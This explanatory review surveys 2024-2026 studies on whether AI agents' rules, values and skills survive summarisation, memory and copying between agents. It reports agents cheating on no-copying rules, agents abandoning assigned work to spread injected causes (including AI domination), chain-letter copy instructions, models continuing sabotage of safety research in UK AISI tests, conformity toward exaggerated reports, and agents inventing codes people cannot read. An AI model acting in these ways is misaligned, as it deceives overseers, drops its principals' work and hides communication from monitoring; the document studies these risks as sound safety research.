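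Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

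Salle and colleagues also checked which of the users' 269 requirements in 44 real sessions between programmers and agents survived the next summary. Summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was asked to build by looking at the half-finished program, but a request not to touch something leaves no trace there.

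When an agent loses a rule from its context, it tends to do whatever its training makes normal. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, scattered 20 unusual project decisions through a long conversation, such as using version 3.11 of the programming language Python rather than 3.12. After three rounds of summarising, 53 per cent of the decisions had disappeared, and the model went back to the usual choices without expressing any doubt. This resembles the prediction that a society which stops teaching its more demanding values will slip back towards the ones people learn most easily. However, a Python version is only a means to an end, so the result shows which choices agents revert to when they lose instructions, but not what they value.

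Training a conversation into a model's weights preserves more of it than summarising does. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of general knowledge from a conversation survived three rounds of summarising, but only 36.3 per cent of corrections to how the agent should do things. Training the model on the conversation instead preserved 94.3 per cent of the general knowledge.

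An agent can lose a rule from its summary and still hold the value behind it, and the loss could even reveal whether it holds that value. An agent that had internalised the rule against copying would keep writing its own code after the rule vanished, whereas one that was only following instructions might start to copy. Salle and colleagues' runs cannot show which kind of agent they had, because the cheating they observed began before the first summary. They suggest that cheating may even cause the rule's omission, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

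### Notes that improve or spoil the work

The clearest effect of memory is on competence. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gave agents 97 banking tasks with simulated customers and four attempts at each. A control agent could search about 700 policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts. Another agent had the same documents and also wrote down lessons after each attempt, with no change to its weights.

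When an agent using Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, its later success rate was 1.6 times that of the control. When it also saw the correct actions after each failure, the rate was 2.6 times that of the control. With Claude Sonnet 5, such corrections raised the success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Some of this gain came from remembering solutions to tasks that came up again, but each model also did better with notes the other had written. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

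Nothing in these results requires a change in values, since the agents were trying to solve the customer's problem all along.

Notes can also make an agent worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents kept rewriting their experience into general lessons. Their performance often improved at first and then declined, sometimes below that of an agent with no memory. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without notes, but began to fail at them as it kept revising its notes. One cause was that agents grouped experiences that only looked alike and drew false lessons from them.

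A change in effort is easier to mistake for a change in values. *No Reset* (2026) compared agents that worked through a series of tasks in one continuous session with agents that started each task afresh. Those in the continuous session wrote 20 to 60 per cent less text. On programming tasks, they inspected 24 to 32 per cent fewer files and began editing sooner. Habit and familiarity explain this at least as well as a loss of concern for thoroughness does. The agents also spent a larger share of their remaining steps on testing, and anyone who already knows a codebase has less need to explore it.

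### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In most of these experiments, someone else supplied the text that might change the agent, but in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models wrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Some models had no assigned goal, some had to make themselves happier, and some had to make themselves better.

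Over 54 runs, all six models kept writing honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts. These themes persisted even in a GPT-4o run that went through 101 versions, although their wording kept changing. Whether a model stopped revising depended more on the model than on its goal. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent.

The ideals in the prompts stayed stable through a hundred rounds of rewriting, which fits the view that training largely determines what a model says it values. If text could easily move a model toward any values, some of the ideals should have become strange. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them. Companies also train assistants to describe themselves as honest and curious, so a model that uses these words may only be repeating its usual self-description.

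Under harsher conditions, some agents do revise their stated values. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each character had a fixed original profile and a copy that it could edit when it reflected on its memories. Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries to the editable copies. Of these, 27 were promises not to deceive themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

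The scarcity may have prompted these promises, but the instructions also told each character to compare its two profiles and decide whether it had changed, which encourages a story of personal growth. When a character with a ruthless profile adds a rule protecting others, the rule may come from the assistant's training. Ng and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations without running the same world with no assigned characters. They also warn that a profile may not match what an agent does. Nothing in the simulation enforces the boundaries, so a character can write that it will never harm anyone and then attack its neighbour on the next turn.

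## Whether values spread and accumulate among AI agents through text

If an agent writes a promise to be honest in its notes and other agents copy it into theirs, the promise can spread through a population whose weights never change. After many rounds of copying and rewriting, the agents might pursue things that no developer intended. The notes from the tedious job carried a shift in stated attitudes from one session to the next, but that single transfer falls far short of a tradition.

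### What accumulation requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin described the conditions for natural selection in 1970, and they apply to text as well as to genes. Texts have to vary, new agents have to inherit them, and a text's effects have to influence how many copies it leaves. For changes to accumulate, copying must also be accurate enough to preserve one change until the next occurs. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a change, about 35 per cent of copies still have it after ten rounds of copying.

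In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a simulation that meets these conditions. Agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, like a fish stock, and can give up some of their own gains to punish each other. They learn how their peers have fared, propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. The proposals provide variation, and the voting and the example of successful peers provide selection. The program preserves the winning rule by showing it to every agent in the next round.

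Some models sustained cooperation better than others. But an agent that votes to limit the harvest may not have acquired a new value, since anyone who wants to keep eating has a reason to protect the fish.

### Donation games and a market for arithmetic

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. Their agents played a donor game, in which one player gives up resources so that another gains more than the donor loses. After each generation the more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those on Gemini 1.5.

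Selection is one possible cause of the rise. Another is that Claude tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it writes a new one, whoever did well in the last generation. The two effects add up:

change in the average = effect of which agents leave copies + effect of rewriting

Suppose four agents donate 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, an average of 5. The two most generous do best, and each leaves two copies. Exact copies would donate 7 on average, so selection adds 2. If the model also makes each copy one unit more generous, the average reaches 8. If an experimenter chose the parents at random instead, the average would still rise by about 1. The experimenter could subtract that from the total rise of 3 to estimate the effect of selection.

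Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that the donor experiment had no comparison without selection, and they included one in their own. They gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged 1 for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it with a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt. In the comparison without selection, the program replaced two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

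| Condition | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charges for tokens, an agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 209 units each time and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. In the market with fines, an agent must be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. Nobody told the agents any of this or gave them feedback, so they could not have been adapting to the incentives on purpose.

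The comparison shows that selection caused the collapse in accuracy, since accuracy rose when prompts evolved without selection. It also makes the gain in the market with fines less impressive, because accuracy rose by 57 points there but by 29 points without selection. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant, and prompts were rewritten more often in the comparison than in the market with fines, so rewriting may explain less than half of that market's gain. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines. The increase in tokens was not significantly larger with fines, so selection may not have contributed to it. The rise in cooperation in the donor game could likewise come partly from Claude's writing habits.

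Selection in this market also changed the agents' accuracy, even though the token charge did not depend on it. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.82 between tokens and accuracy. A value could spread the same way if agents that held it happened to be cheaper to run.

These agents probably did not acquire new values, however. Late prompts in the market with the token charge included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations". An agent that multiplies five-digit numbers without writing down its working will usually get the wrong answer, whatever its values. Giving the silent agents a calculator would help test this. If they then submitted correct answers, the market had only taken away their means of calculating them.

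### Two studies of Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote while people look on. Li, Li and Zhou studied it in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), when it had about 2.6 million registered agents. They represented each post as a vector, as the studies of books did with words. After the first few days, the average post hardly changed from one day to the next, but individual posts still differed greatly, and phrases kept appearing and disappearing. Agents barely adapted to the votes they received or to the agents they talked to, and none kept a leading position for long. Li and colleagues suggest that what an agent posts depends mostly on its underlying model or its initial prompt.

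Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report more social behavior in *MoltNet*. They followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month and looked for typical kinds of post in 189 of its larger communities. A language model judged that 130 of these had at least one clear convention. Agents also objected when others broke the conventions. In February, automated posts for trading a token flooded the site, with more than 350,000 on a single day. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to such trading, and 305 of them were complaints.

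Agents also strayed from their declared personas. Feng and colleagues scored how closely each agent's posts and comments matched its description of itself. Among agents active for at least a week, the average score fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the whole week. When the researchers randomly paired posts and comments with other agents' descriptions, the median score was 0.491, so over the week an agent's writing matched its own description about as closely as it matched another agent's.

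Most of these findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A cooking community can have a standard form of recipe post without its agents influencing each other, because its description asks for recipes and agents interested in food join it. About 86 per cent of agents were active in only one community. Complaints about spam may come from training, since human forums are full of them. Half of the communities that discussed the flood without receiving any of it also complained.

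An agent can also abandon its persona without becoming more like its neighbours. An agent told to be a pirate who loves astronomy may gradually begin to write like an ordinary assistant. Its score then falls, even if it has ignored every other agent on the site. The persona came only from the owner's instructions, and the habits that replaced it came from the model's weights.

The studies conflict over feedback. Li and colleagues found that agents ignore it, whereas Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post and drifted further from their personas. The drift may not be a response to feedback, because scores were falling over time anyway, so posts after any given date would tend to match the persona less well than posts before it. The increase in posting could also be an effect of timing. If votes were most plentiful in the site's early weeks, many agents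 would have had their most popular post early and most of their other posts after it. A better test would be to give extra votes to randomly chosen posts and check whether the agents that wrote them changed.

Both studies measure what agents write about, not what they would give up for anything.

### Stable agents in a distorted population

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) studied values more directly. It based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Agents with these personas then held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, an agent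 saved a summary that included the conversation's likely effect on the agent's values.

Only 2 to 7 per cent of the personas drifted over repeated conversations, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. The population ended up with a different mix of values from the people it was supposed to represent. Moderate personas tended to become traditional and concerned with survival, and some combinations that are rare among real people became much too common.

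A population can be wrong in this way while its members hardly change, as these invented figures for 100 personas show:

| | Moderate | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 60 | 40 |
| Expressed in the first conversations | 30 | 70 |
| Expressed after many conversations | 26 | 74 |

The share of moderates fell from a majority to about a quarter, but only four personas changed their minds. Most of the shift happened before anyone could have been persuaded, when the model first spoke as the personas described to it. Comparing only the first and last rows could therefore give the false impression that traditional values had spread by persuasion.

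The low rate of drift is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because an agent that never adopted its assigned values cannot show that it would have kept them. Each agent also reread a record of its earlier positions before every new conversation, which probably helped it repeat them. Removing details such as age and religion from the personas made some models more faithful to the assigned values, so stereotypes about those groups may have caused part of the initial failure. The population remained distorted even without those details.

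### Whether apparent norms rest on shared expectations

Agents that behave alike may share a norm, or they may only be copying each other. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish these by asking agents what they expected. Twelve agents in groups of four played a game for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 10 units and chose how many to put into its group's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each unit it contributed, while the group as a whole got 1.6. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent how much members typically contribute and how much they ought to.

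The answers became more alike over time, but agents agreed more closely about what others did than about what was right. In groups that could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of the answers about typical contributions fell to about 0.1 units by the end, while it was still about 0.3 for the answers about what members ought to give. Agents that had given less than they said was right tended to give more in the next round, except those running GPT-4o-mini.

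Merely asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. The program showed agents their earlier answers when they next had to decide, so the questions worked partly as a reminder to behave well. This makes it hard to tell whether a norm was already there, because the agents may have had no settled idea of a proper contribution until someone asked for one. All four models were also small by the standards of 2026.

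Even if the agents did share an expectation, that would not show they had internalised a norm. Some may have contributed only while others did, like the villager who avoids whale meat only while the neighbours do. To test this, an experimenter could move an agent to a group that contributes nothing, remove its earlier answers about what is right, and keep only its record of past rounds. If it kept contributing, it would have something closer to an internalised norm.

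Agents that only follow others can also end up doing what none of them would choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that conformity can drive a population of individually well-behaved agents into stable bad behaviour. Suppose ten agents prefer honest reports but exaggerate when at least seven of the others do. If eight exaggerate at the start, all ten soon do, and none has a reason to stop. If only five exaggerate at the start, all ten return to honesty, even though their values are the same in both cases.

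### Languages that weaker models can learn but not invent

It is easier to show that agents transmit skills. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents treat an alien called the Veyru. One agent could see the symptoms and apply treatments, and the other knew which treatment each symptom required. The treatment for each symptom changed every round, so memorising them didn't help. Each character the agents sent used up one second of the time they had to save the patient.

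When time was short, pairs running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 often invented compact codes that people could not understand. They did this only if they could also use free messages between patients to discuss earlier rounds. The codes had a grammar that let agents form and understand new expressions. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, did not invent languages under the same conditions.

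The researchers then replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer. The newcomer could read earlier messages and see what the agents had done in response, but not the discussions in which they had agreed on the code. Newcomers still learned the code, partly by asking what unfamiliar expressions meant. Even models too weak to invent a language could learn one from others' use of it, just as most people who read could never have invented writing.

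This is good evidence that text can pass on abilities that some of the agents could not have developed alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues see potential for cumulative culture here, although that would also require later agents to keep improving what they inherit. As with the banking agents' written lessons, competence spread rather than values, since the newcomers had the task of saving the Veyru from the start.

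### Goals that favour their own copying

A goal might also spread because agents that hold it want others to hold it too. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing that lasts, but occasionally it writes a note in a shared memory to make later instances care about the issue, and some of those instances write further notes. A rare attitude could become common this way, even though the AI had passed every test before its release.

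Mallen argues that long-term goals have an advantage in spreading between agents. An agent that wants to change a company's policy over several years needs later agents to share its goal, while one that only wants to finish today's report has no reason to influence them. If 20 later sessions read each note an agent leaves, and 1 in 100 of them passes on a wish about today's report, each note leads to an average of 0.2 new ones and the wish dies out. If 1 in 10 passes on the long-term goal, each note leads to an average of two new ones, and the number of new notes doubles every round.

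The argument explains how such a goal could spread once an agent has it and can act on it, but not how often agents will form such goals. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, a commenter objects that selection over long periods is slow. If memories survive according to how much they help with six-month projects, for example, there will be few rounds of variation and selection. At that pace, the 25 rounds of the arithmetic market would take more than twelve years. The objection applies less to a goal that makes agents write new notes straight away, because such a goal can spread before a project succeeds.

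Mallen acknowledged in 2025 that the risk was speculative and that nobody had seen a clear example. Researchers have since shown that goals designed to spread can do so through agents' files. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues put six agents on a programming project and instructed one of them to believe in a cause and win over the rest. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the cause at the end. In one team, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, agents began writing software to translate whale calls.

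Harmless causes such as whale welfare generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. So the weights again made some changes much easier than others. Capability alone does not explain the pattern, because GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 to another set of messages that asked agents to take a particular action.

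Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed ideas along chains of agents that met in pairs. The program erased each agent's context after a meeting, so an idea could survive only in the agent's files. If a carrier converts a share p of the agents it meets, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p agents. If p is 16 per cent, for example, each carrier would have to meet more than six.

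Some ideas survived ten meetings nearly intact, while others changed but spread just as well. A message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the Linux systems the agents ran on. A call for AI rights lost its demands and became a promise to treat the next mind as real. In these chains, the agents kept passing messages on after the original values were lost. The ideas that kept their content usually came with instructions to copy the text word for word, so they could spread like chain letters, regardless of what their readers cared about.

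The experiments therefore support only part of Mallen's argument. They show that agents can pass a goal through files and that some will drop their assigned work to pursue it, which is a real loss to them if they still cared about that work. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the instruction to spread it, whereas Mallen expects agents with a long-term goal to spread it without being told to. Many converted agents also wrote in the style of science fiction, with talk of resonance and awakening, so they may have been joining in a story. The researchers found several attempts to spread ideas this way on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful.

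The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests a simpler kind of inheritance. It shows a model a record of earlier reasoning and actions that begin to sabotage safety research, then observes what the model does next. It has tested several Claude models this way, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Early results from tests of this kind suggest that frontier models sometimes continue the misconduct. A model could do so just by continuing the pattern in the record, without aiming to get others to do the same.

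To test Mallen's claim directly, an experimenter could give some agents a goal that will take years and others an equally important one that they can achieve today. Both groups could write to a shared memory, but neither would be told to spread its goal. If the long-term goal appeared in later agents' notes more often than the short-term one, and those agents gave up something else to pursue it, the goal would have spread because of what it made its holders want.
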